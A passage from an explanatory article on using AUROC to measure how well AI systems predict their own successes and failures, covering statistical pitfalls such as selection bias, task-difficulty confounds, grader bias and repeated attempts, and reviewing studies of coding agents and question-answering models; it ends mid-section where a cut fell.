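Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, illustrate this with 1,000 programs that each guess 20 coin flips. There is an 18% chance that at least one of them gets 18 or more right. They also simulated 1,000 independent classifiers that all had a true AUROC of 0.90, using 3,000 cases of which 51 were positive. The best observed AUROC averaged 0.956, and 95% of the best scores lay between 0.949 and 0.966. Reporting the best score would therefore overstate that classifier's true AUROC by almost 0.06 on average. Each classifier's score can vary this much despite the 3,000 cases because so few of them are positive.

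Fewer candidates can cause the same problem when there are fewer tasks. Suppose ten prompts all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and we test each on 100 tasks, half of them successes. The standard error is 0.052, and the best of ten independent results is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, so we expect the winner to score 0.78.

The scores of real prompts and models are correlated, because they are tested on the same tasks and tend to make similar mistakes. If the ten AUROCs have a correlation of 0.75, the expected highest score falls to about 0.74. Møllersen and Holsbø's AUROC simulation leaves out this correlation, but their accuracy simulations include it. With a true accuracy of 90%, the best of 1,000 classifiers averaged 91.7% when they were independent and 91.4% when they were correlated. Their figure of 0.956 is therefore probably too high for 1,000 versions of the same model.

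The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of tasks and report its AUROC on another. If there are too few tasks to split, researchers should at least report the AUROC of every prompt they tried.

### Comparing systems on a common subset

Researchers sometimes compare systems only on the tasks for which every system gave a usable answer and confidence. This keeps the tasks the same, but the set of tasks then depends on the least reliable system. If that system crashes on the hardest tasks, those tasks are left out of every other system's AUROC too.

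A stricter version keeps only the tasks that both systems completed or both failed. Each AUROC then uses the same pairs, so the paired DeLong test applies. But this selection can inflate the scores. Suppose two systems each know their exact chance of success on 300 tasks, and their results are independent at each level of difficulty:

| Tasks | Chance of success | Both succeed | Both fail | Only one succeeds |
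|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 100 medium | 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 hard | 10% | 1 | 81 | 18 |

Each system has an AUROC of 0.86 on all 300 tasks and 0.96 on the 214 tasks where both succeed or both fail. Keeping only those 214 tasks removes half the medium tasks but only 18% of the others, and medium tasks are the hardest to sort into successes and failures.

Comparing the systems only on a common subset also removes every task that only one system can do. A team that uses both systems most needs their confidences on those tasks, because each one succeeds only if it goes to the right system. A common subset can be a useful extra check, but the main comparison should use every task in the set, with the number of missing confidences reported for each system.

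## Can AUROC be high for reasons other than self-knowledge?

Yes. Suppose an AI attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It gives every easy task 90% confidence and completes 90 of them, and it gives every hard task 10% confidence and completes 10. Within each group all the confidences are equal, so AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the groups gives these pairs:

| | 10 failures on easy tasks | 90 failures on hard tasks |
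|---|---|---|
| 90 successes on easy tasks | 900 ties | 8,100 wins |
| 10 successes on hard tasks | 100 losses | 900 ties |

If ties count as half a point, the total is 9,000 points out of 10,000, so AUROC is 0.90. All of the discrimination comes from telling easy tasks from hard ones, and the AI cannot tell which ten easy tasks it will fail.

The groups can also be single questions that a model answers many times. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give the same arithmetic for two questions with ten answers each, where AUROC is 0.9 over all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question. Or the groups can be AI systems. If a strong agent completes 90% of its tasks and a weak one 10%, a predictor that uses only the agent's identity gets an AUROC of 0.90. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns about this after finding that AUROC can stay high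 even when the estimates of task difficulty are useless.

Pooling can also hide discrimination. Suppose an AI completes 90 of 100 maths tasks, with 60% confidence on the successes and 50% on the failures. It completes 10 of 100 history tasks, with 95% confidence on the successes and 90% on the failures. AUROC is 1 within each subject but only 0.19 overall, because the AI is much more confident in the subject it is bad at. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) reports a milder real case, in which Llama 3.3 70B had to recall whether it or the user had supplied a word. When the model received feedback, its confidence tracked its accuracy better on the user's words. Its AUROC over all words still fell below 0.5, because its confidence differed between the two kinds of word.

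### Does recognising hard tasks count?

The AI in the first example knows which tasks it will fail, in the limited sense that AUROC measures. Its estimates are also calibrated, and a team could use them to assign the hard tasks to someone else. But anyone who can tell easy tasks from hard ones could produce the same estimates without knowing anything about this AI.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes confidence, which belongs to one model and its answer, from difficulty, which belongs to a task and a population of solvers. Evidence of self-knowledge therefore has to come from tasks where the two differ, such as a task that most models solve but the tested model doesn't. The small model in *Blind Spots* failed this kind of test. It gave 88% confidence to a task it never solved, and a much stronger model gave that task 88% too.

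One check is to compute AUROC for a difficulty baseline, such as the share of other models that solved each task. If other models also complete 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, the baseline gets 0.90 as well, and the AI's confidence predicts its outcomes no better than the baseline does. Both AUROCs are computed on the same outcomes, so the paired DeLong test can compare them.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, used a stricter version. They tested XConf, which adjusts a model's stated confidence using its record on similar tasks, with four models on nine benchmarks. To control for difficulty, they scored each task by how many of the other three models solved it, and compared successes with failures only where the scores were equal. XConf's AUROC was still 0.79, which is 0.05 higher than that of plain stated confidence (about 0.74).

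So a good deal of discrimination seems to remain after controlling for difficulty. But three models can produce only four difficulty scores, so tasks with the same score must still differ somewhat in difficulty. The score for tasks that no other model solved, for example, covers both tricky tasks and impossible ones.

Another check is to have a different model make the predictions. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two large models to predict, from an exam question alone, whether Llama3-70B would answer it correctly. Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness. I don't think these two results support that conclusion much, because Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right, so a predictor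 that always answered "yes" would do about as well as either model.

Their other results are better evidence that AUROC can be high without self-knowledge. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. A small model trained on the records of eight models had an average AUROC 0.041 higher than versions trained only on the records of the model they had to predict.

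Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that the same questions are hard for different models, and that this was hiding whatever models know about themselves. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using internal states recorded while a model processed the question. The classifiers did about as well with another model's states as with the model's own. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so anything that predicts one model's success mostly predicts the other's.

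On the remaining questions, where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% over the other model's states in predicting its success on facts, and none on maths. Using only these questions puts the other model's states at a disadvantage, because any information they contain about that model's own success now leads to the wrong prediction. The result is therefore better evidence that some model-specific knowledge exists than of how much there is.

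Work with other methods points to a small personal component as well:

- Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had models either answer a question or pass it to a simulated teammate. After controlling for surface signs of difficulty, the choice still reflected the model's internal uncertainty, with partial correlations of at most 0.3 to 0.5.
- *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) finds that the model's own contribution is much smaller than earlier work reported once shortcuts in the questions are controlled.
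- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) looks at tendencies such as flattery instead of correctness. Frontier models' predictions about themselves fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.79 looks high beside these, but their models rated finished work. A finished answer contains evidence about that attempt, which another model could also read. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a model's record with another model's record on the same tasks, AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six datasets. That drop may be a fairer measure of how much self-knowledge contributes.

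The reason for a high AUROC matters little when deciding which tasks to hand over, because a correct warning is useful whatever it is based on. It matters when the tasks are all about equally hard, or when someone has to choose between several attempts at one task. Zhou and colleagues tested five models on mathematics and science questions, using four scores based on token probabilities. In all 20 combinations of model and score, the score was better at ranking questions by how often the model got them right than at ranking answers to the same question by correctness. Part of that gap may come from averaging, since a question's mean score over many answers is less noisy than the score of one answer. But for GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores ranked answers to the same question only about as well as chance.

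### When the outcome is in the transcript

An AI that rates its work after finishing a task may simply read the result in the transcript. WebShop, a simulated online shop, prints a numerical reward after the purchase. Zhang and colleagues found this reward in 30% to 60% of the stored transcripts, depending on the model, and none of the runs without it had succeeded. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, agents usually fail by running out of steps, so the end of the transcript reveals the failure.

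Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.95 in two environments where the run shows whether it failed, but 0.72 in AppWorld, where a failed run looks clean. XConf scored at least 0.98 on ALFWorld after the run but only 0.76 to 0.85 when it had to predict success before the first action. When the run reveals the outcome, an AUROC of 0.95 mainly shows that the model can recognize that outcome from the record of the run.

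### Four AUROCs for one agent

When an agent gives its confidence at every step, that confidence may also depend on how far the run has gone. Hathidara studied this in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld (a set of text adventure games). At each step, the agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave its confidence in the whole run rather than in its next action. Each step counted as a success or a failure according to how its run ended.

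A step from a successful run can have higher confidence because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because of where the step falls in the run. Hathidara computes four AUROCs to separate these reasons:

- **Pooled AUROC** compares every step from a successful run with every step from a failed run, so all three reasons can raise it.
- **Between-task AUROC** first replaces each confidence with the task's average. Steps from the same task then tie, and only the ranking of tasks counts.
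- **Within-task AUROC** compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages over tasks. Task difficulty can't contribute.
- **Within-task AUROC at the same step** compares first steps only with first steps, second steps with second steps, and so on. Neither difficulty nor position can contribute.

A made-up case shows why the step-matched version is needed. An agent starts every run at 80% confidence and drops ten points per step, whatever happens. One attempt at a task succeeds after two steps (80, 70), and another fails after four (80, 70, 60, 50). Pairing each confidence from the successful run with each from the failed run gives eight pairs, which score six points when ties count as half, so within-task AUROC is 0.75. At the same step the confidences are always equal, so the step-matched AUROC is 0.5. The within-task score is higher only because the failed run lasts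 longer and contains more low confidences.

Hathidara trained the agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for confidence close to the eventual outcome. The first experiments used recorded runs. To see how well success could be predicted without the agent's confidence, Hathidara also fitted a regression using only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The last column shows the AUROC of the trained confidence after subtracting the part that these two measures could predict.

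| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and length alone | Trained confidence after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, a predictor that ignored the agent's confidence had an AUROC more than 0.1 higher than the trained confidence. The trained agent had still learned something else, because after the same adjustment the untrained confidence was near chance, with AUROCs of 0.534, 0.479 and 0.509.

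It could have learned task difficulty. Each game had only one recorded run, so Hathidara couldn't compare attempts at the same task. The WebShop result is also based on about 20 successes, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.773 to 0.910, includes the AUROC of 0.799 obtained from step number and length.

The second set of experiments trained the agent on live ALFWorld runs and tested it on 128 new tasks. Of the four training methods that rewarded accurate confidence, the table shows the one with the largest pooled gain. The first three rows use only the first three steps of each run, where step number alone has an AUROC of about 0.50. The last row uses all steps.

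| AUROC | Untrained | Trained | Change on shared tasks | 95% confidence interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.790 | +0.101 | 0.069 to 0.134 |
| Between-task | 0.825 | 0.897 | +0.072 | 0.029 to 0.115 |
| Within-task | 0.606 | 0.661 | −0.092 | −0.262 to 0.062 |
| Within-task at the same step | 0.633 | 0.667 | +0.035 | −0.060 to 0.140 |

Hathidara concludes that the agent learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. The first claim is reasonably well supported, although this was the only one of the four methods with a clear between-task gain. The second rests on a lack of evidence for improvement within tasks, and the within-task intervals are wide enough to include a modest one.

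The live TextWorld run showed a within-task gain of 0.070 over the first three steps (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.130). But the trained agent's within-task AUROC was still only 0.506, and Hathidara couldn't tell whether the gain came from the confidence reward or from the agent learning to write its confidence in the right format.

### Why only mixed outcomes count

In the within-task row, the score rises from 0.606 to 0.661 but the change is negative, because the three numbers come from different sets of tasks. A task counts toward within-task AUROC only if the agent both succeeded and failed at it, since otherwise there are no pairs to compare. The untrained agent had 20 such tasks and the trained agent had 15, and the change is calculated only on the seven they shared.

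On the other 108 of the 128 tasks, the untrained agent's outcomes did not vary. It solved 18 every time and failed 90 every time. Within-task AUROC therefore describes only the tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and a better agent will have a different set of these. In live WebShop runs, where the agent succeeded about 1% of the time, only two or three tasks had mixed outcomes, too few for an estimate.

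More attempts bring more tasks into the calculation. A task that the agent completes 90% of the time has a 34% chance of producing both successes and failures in four attempts, and an 81% chance in 16. Researchers also have to decide how to weight the tasks. Hathidara and Zhou and colleagues count each task equally. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) defines a similar measure that counts each pair of one success and one failure equally. With six attempts, a task with three successes has nine such pairs and a task with one success has five. Counting tasks equally therefore gives more influence to scores that rest on a single success than counting pairs equally does.

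### Why attempts, prompts and steps aren't extra tasks

Repeating a task many times makes a dataset look much larger than it is. Suppose an AI attempts 20 tasks ten times each, with the same confidence and the same result every time. It succeeds at half of them, and AUROC is 0.70. A program that treats the 200 results as independent gives a standard error of 0.037 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. But the repeats added no information, so the correct interval is the one for 20 tasks, 0.47 to 0.93.

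Bootstrapping whole tasks fixes this, as it does for groups of related tasks. We draw each task with all ten of its attempts, so the spread of the AUROCs reflects how much they depend on which tasks we chose. In this extreme case, the interval is about three times as wide as the one from resampling single results. Real attempts vary, so the true interval usually lies between the two.

The same goes for rewording the prompt, as in the medical study where six errors in 108 trials could have come from two patient descriptions. Counting each step separately is worse, because all the steps in a run share one outcome by definition. An agent that fails after 30 steps adds 30 failures to the data, though it failed only once. In the live ALFWorld test, the untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of the steps came from successful attempts.

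Hathidara resampled whole tasks for the live experiments but single steps for the recorded runs, and notes that the intervals for the recorded runs therefore understate the uncertainty. Using one score per attempt stops long runs from dominating the AUROC. When that score was the average confidence over the first three steps, the untrained agent's pooled AUROC was 0.798 and its within-task AUROC was 0.658 (interval 0.509 to 0.806).

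### When the grader makes random mistakes

So far we have assumed that the answers were correctly marked as right or wrong. A test suite can check a program, but free-text answers need a grader, which may be a person, a formula that counts shared words or another language model.

If the grader makes mistakes at random, AUROC moves towards 0.5, because some recorded successes are really failures and the reverse. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a grader that flips each result with probability *p*:

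Measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2*p*) + *p*

If 10% of the labels marking success or failure are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.66. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks, so it takes more tasks to detect.

The formula works when successes and failures are equally common. Grading errors lower AUROC much more when the set is imbalanced. Suppose an AI completes 1,900 of 2,000 tasks, and the grader gets 5% of the results wrong. It marks 95 successes as failures and 5 failures as successes, so half of the 190 recorded failures are really successes. A true AUROC of 0.80 then falls to 0.65, while the formula gives 0.77.

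Random grading mistakes don't favour any method on average, but they can still change a ranking by chance. When *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added random noise to the grades, the order of confidence methods changed.

### When grader and confidence share a bias

Grading mistakes are more serious when they are related to the AI's confidence. Suppose an AI is 90% confident in short answers and 60% confident in long ones, and gets half of each right. With 100 answers of each kind, its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the grader marks 20 of the 50 correct long answers wrong for being too wordy. The grader has now marked 50 short answers and 30 long ones correct. AUROC rises to 0.60, although the AI's confidence still doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

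In practice, AUROC can be high because the grader and the confidence method both penalise long answers. A common grader, ROUGE-L, measures the overlap between an answer and a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the overlap score is 0.29, and with the usual cutoff of 0.5 the answer counts as wrong. The probability of a whole answer also falls with length, so a confidence score based on it tends to be low for the same long answers and seems to predict errors.

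*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that any bias shared by the grader and the confidence method distorts AUROC, whether or not it involves answer length. In practice, researchers compute the chance that an answer *graded* right has higher confidence than an answer graded wrong. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to confidence, they add noise but favour no method. If the mistakes are more common where a particular method gives low or high confidence, they raise or lower that method's score, and collecting more answers doesn't remove the error.

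They then compared eight confidence methods on four question-answering datasets and four models. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Answer length alone was a competitive confidence method under most of the graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it came last when a language model was the judge.

Four people each marked 450 answers to test which graders were reliable. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between graders and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The people agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.86, and the judge model agreed with them at 0.80 to 0.85. ROUGE-L with the cutoff of 0.5 had a kappa of 0. Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models, but only after checking them against human grades for the task in question.

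Judge models can be biased. Santilli and colleagues suggest that a judge might favor the wording used in confident answers, and Liu and colleagues note that judges may prefer answers written by themselves or similar models. Letting a model grade its own work is especially risky. When Zhang and colleagues filled XConf's record with the model's own verdicts, the verdicts were wrong on exactly the answers that the model had gotten wrong with high confidence.

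Researchers can also make a method look better through their choice of grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favourable grader for each method and counted how often that method ranked in the top three. The share rose from 12.5% to 44.4% for perplexity, a score based on average token probability, and from 31% to 56% for answer length.

They propose several remedies:

- Use several judges with different models and prompts, compute AUROC with each one's grades, and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the score could reach 0.04. Four judges roughly halved it, and more than about ten added little.
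- Use tasks that a program can check exactly, such as code with unit tests or text that must meet fixed rules.
- Test whether uncertainty rises on unanswerable questions, or when someone shuffles the words of a passage.
- Combine the results with Elo ratings, as in chess, by treating each pairing of model and dataset as a game between two confidence methods.

Averaging several judges' scores removes only the biases they don't share. If every judge is biased toward the same style, averaging ten of them will keep that bias. Unanswerable questions and shuffled passages don't need a grader, but they test whether a model can detect strange input, which is a different skill from judging whether its own answer is right.

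Liu and colleagues avoid graders by using multiple-choice questions. They present each option as if the model had written it and measure the model's confidence in it, so the labels are certain and take almost no work to produce. But the model didn't write those answers, so this tests its confidence in given text more than in its own work. Exactly checkable tasks are the best of these remedies for testing an AI's confidence in its own success, because they keep the AI's own attempts and leave the least room for a shared bias.

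## How well do current AI systems tell their successes from their failures?

Current AI systems usually tell their successes from their failures better than chance, though often not by much. In early 2026, coding agents that predicted or reviewed their own software repairs had AUROCs between about 0.5 and 0.65. Models that rate their answers to exam and trivia questions mostly get between 0.6 and 0.8, and the highest figures for systems from the second half of 2026 are between 0.85 and 0.90. The tasks differ too much for these figures to show whether self-assessment is improving, or how fast.

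### Forecasts on 1,140 short coding tasks

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they would solve each of the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench, and separately had them write the code. They warned in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". Every model's predictions still overstated how many tasks it solved.

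Most of the models had an AUROC above 0.5. AUROC rose with general ability among the Claude models but showed no such trend among the Llama or GPT models, and most Claude models still scored below several non-Claude models. The task set is large enough to make these comparisons fairly reliable. For a model that solves half the tasks and has an AUROC of 0.70, the 95% confidence interval is only about ±0.03.

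The models had to answer with hidden reasoning switched off, so the results may not carry over to the way people normally use them.

### How some models earned more without ranking better

The second experiment was the contract game, in which a correct program earns $1 and a wrong one costs $1. This time the models could learn from experience, because each conversation contained the results of their earlier contracts.

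Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every one had failed. They used all 512 possible orders of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, so each position in the series had exactly 256 of each kind. If a model accepts a share T of the contracts it can complete and a share F of those it can't, its average profit per contract offered is:

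Profit = (T − F) / 2 dollars

Suppose a model accepts every contract, so T and F are both 1 and it earns nothing. It then accepts only 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and its profit rises to 20 cents per contract, or $1.80 over nine. But if the model changed only by raising its confidence threshold, it has moved along the same ROC curve, and its AUROC hasn't changed.

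Claude Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve over the nine contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half of them, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, yet it accepted almost as many contracts as before and earned roughly nothing. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 made the big gains in profit, though their AUROCs rose only a little.

These models turned down many contracts while still expecting to succeed at well over half, because they were risk-averse. Their decisions nearly always matched a cautious threshold on their own stated confidence. If a model accepts contracts only at 80% or above, and most of its estimates lie between 80% and 85%, then lowering every estimate by four points makes it decline most of them. Its mean confidence drops by only those four points, and its ranking of the tasks stays the same.

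The AUROCs from this game exclude every task that some models solve and others fail. The remaining tasks are easier to sort, and a model can do so with only a general sense of what is hard for language models. The 4,608 contracts also came from only 464 tasks, and by a rough calculation the 512 contracts at any one position cover about 300 different tasks. Confidence intervals that treat all 512 as independent are therefore somewhat too narrow.

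### Asking again after every step

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, could make up to 70 tool calls per task. The models estimated their chance of success after each call and again after submitting the repair.

Most of the models didn't give better estimates as they learned about the task. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first tool call.

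The Claude Sonnet models' AUROC rose during the early steps and later fell below its starting value. The models quickly grew confident on the tasks they would complete, which separated those tasks from the rest. Then their confidence also gradually rose on the tasks they would fail, and the gap closed. For several of the models, AUROC recovered when the final prompt made them reflect on the submitted repair. A single AUROC for an agent therefore means little unless we know at which step the agent gave its confidence.

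### One hundred harder repairs

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues ran a smaller study on harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the AUROCs with the paper's bootstrap 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Successes | Failures | Before the attempt | After, ordinary review | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 65 | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
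| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 78 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 73 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

A reader can work out the width of these intervals from the counts alone, using the Hanley–McNeil formula. For GPT-5.2-Codex before the attempt, the formula's three terms are 0.24, 2.21 and 5.77. Dividing their sum, about 8.2, by the 2,275 pairs gives a variance of 0.0036. The standard error is therefore 0.060 and the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.74, almost the same as the bootstrap interval.

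None of the three models clearly beat chance before the attempt. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1's stated confidence had a similar AUROC of 0.648, but that figure comes from 296 right decisions and 258 wrong ones. The paper gives an interval of 0.61 to 0.70, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Before attempting the tasks, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it completed 22% of them. Nearly all its estimates were close to 100%, so they varied too little to be of much use in ranking the tasks.

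The estimates made during the run were no more useful. Claude's mean confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the run to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell about as much on the repairs that worked as on those that didn't. Claude's AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, while Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64 and GPT's stayed near 0.53. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, too few to draw firm conclusions from these changes.

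Failure may be easier to predict than it appears from these numbers. Mammen and colleagues tested a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on shorter tasks in three programming environments. Its token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.63, much like the agents' stated estimates, while the best predictor trained on its activations reached 0.71 to 0.84. Training agents to state their confidence, as Hathidara did, is another way to get better predictions from them.

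### What three agreeing differences show

The estimates made before the attempt had the higher AUROC in all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, by 0.04, 0.02 and 0.09, but none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues call the agreement across models "suggestive", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

If timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would still all point the same way one time in four. That is the right figure to use, rather than the one-in-eight chance that all three would favour the earlier estimates, because Kaddour and colleagues found this direction counterintuitive. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because all three models attempted the same 100 tasks. A few deceptively simple bugs could therefore mislead every reviewer.

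The average difference is 0.05. If we assume each model's two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5, and ignore the shared tasks, the standard error of this average is about 0.04 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.12. Under the same assumption, a study of one model would need more than 1,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05.

So we can't conclude that agents judge their chances better before they start. But seeing the finished patch is unlikely to help these models much, since the interval allows an average gain of only about 0.02. This second result matters more to anyone who planned to rely on agents to review their own patches.

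### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a more hostile review prompt, which told the agent to find problems in the patch before estimating its chance of success. Confidence fell in all three models. Lower confidence alone improves an overconfident system's calibration, so they checked which patches it fell on.

| Model | Drop on successful patches | Drop on failed patches | p-value for the difference |
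|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

With GPT, the bug-finding prompt lowered confidence by about the same amount across patches and did not improve AUROC. Recalibration can lower confidence with less compute. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews brought GPT's ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled estimates must stay close to 35% for every patch, so the low ECE is less impressive than it sounds.

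With Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the failed patches, and AUROC rose by 0.06 and 0.09 respectively. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a small patch that looked right but failed. The bug-finding reviewer identified that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the patch 25%. The prompt is meant to work this way, but the p-values are too high to show that it does so reliably. Each bug-finding review also cost $0.52, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

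### Before and after solving a problem

*Beyond Calibration* (October 2026) compares the same two moments on short-answer problems. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 500 mathematics questions, 400 logic puzzles and 750 trivia questions. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Subject | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.567 ± 0.053 | 0.606 ± 0.051 |
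| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.719 ± 0.047 | 0.751 ± 0.048 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.679 ± 0.055 | 0.690 ± 0.049 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.656 ± 0.055 | 0.703 ± 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.500 ± 0.092 | 0.791 ± 0.085 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.767 ± 0.057 | 0.695 ± 0.049 |

In mathematics, Claude's confidence before solving was useless for picking out the questions it would get right, but its confidence afterwards was quite a good guide. The AUROC gain of 0.291 is more than four standard errors, even if we treat the two AUROCs as independent. The other four gains are small enough to be noise. In logic, Claude got worse and became more overconfident, perhaps because a long, tidy chain of deductions looks convincing even when one step is wrong.

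Cut-off answers could explain the gain in mathematics. The experiment limited answers to 450 tokens, roughly a page of text, and the model could have rated unfinished solutions low without checking any mathematics. The paper doesn't report how many answers were cut off, or how many succeeded and failed. The ±0.09 margins suggest that successes and failures were unevenly split or that some results were missing, since 500 questions with an even split would give about ±0.05 at an AUROC of 0.5.

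Both models did worse on 201 questions about local events, written in Marathi by native speakers. Claude's AUROC was 0.558 before answering and 0.616 after, and GPT-5.4's was 0.521 and 0.579. Translating the standard questions into Marathi had changed AUROC much less, so the unfamiliar subject matter probably lowered it more than the language did. Language can still affect AUROC, however. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested ten small open-weight models in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* and found that requesting answers in the language of the question raised AUROC on two of three benchmarks.

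### Why this seems to contradict the coding study

*Beyond Calibration* finds that models' confidence usually ranks their answers better after solving a task than before, while Kaddour and colleagues tend to find the opposite. Differences in the information available to the models explain much of this conflict.

In *Beyond Calibration*, the model starts with only the question and later also has its own worked answer. The worked answer adds a lot of information, especially in mathematics, where the written steps often show that a derivation has failed to reach a result.

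Kaddour and colleagues' agents started with much more information. Before the attempt they could search the code and read its history, so they could already tell much of what the repair involved. The reviewer then got the patch, but it couldn't run any code or see how the patch was produced, including any dead ends. The patch added some information, but it also gave the reviewer a reason to be reassured. One agent estimated a 45% chance of success before a repair, reasoning that no one was likely to find the right setting without outside documentation. The reviewer, shown a plausible patch that failed, estimated 82%.

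The two results are also largely compatible statistically. Under the same assumption about correlation, GPT-5.2-Codex's change from before to after could be anywhere from −0.16 to 0.08, and GPT-5.4's small gains are well within this range. Only Claude's gain in mathematics is far outside it, but that comparison is between mathematics questions and software repairs.

### What more samples add

In March 2026, Del and colleagues measured how much AUROC improves when a model answers each question several times. They tested three open-weight reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 question sets. The table gives averages over models and question sets.

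| Subject | Stated confidence, one answer | Stated confidence, eight answers | Agreement, eight answers | Both signals, two answers | Both signals, eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement between answers with stated confidence gave a higher AUROC with two answers per question than either signal alone gave with eight. This is partly because agreement between two answers sorts the questions into only two groups, leaving the questions within each group tied, and stated confidence breaks those ties. AUROC stayed almost the same for most weightings of the two signals.

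Del and colleagues conclude that mathematics gains the most, and suggest that this may be because developers train reasoning models heavily on it. The evidence that combining signals especially helps in mathematics is weaker than the averages suggest, because one of the three mathematics sets, AIME, has only 60 problems but counts as much as the sets with more than 1,300. On AIME, using both signals with two answers instead of one stated confidence raised AUROC by 0.231. The average gain on the other two mathematics sets was 0.079, not far above the 0.064 in other subjects.

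The paper's margins also leave out the main source of error, the choice of questions, because they come from redrawing a model's answers to the same questions. For GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the margin is ±0.013. If a model failed 5% of these problems, the Hanley–McNeil formula would give a 95% confidence interval of at least ±0.05. So the study is good evidence that a second answer helps on these questions, but weaker evidence about how much it would help on new ones.

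Subjects differed as much as methods did. With one answer, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.792 on business questions and 0.574 on law.

### Systems from the second half of 2026

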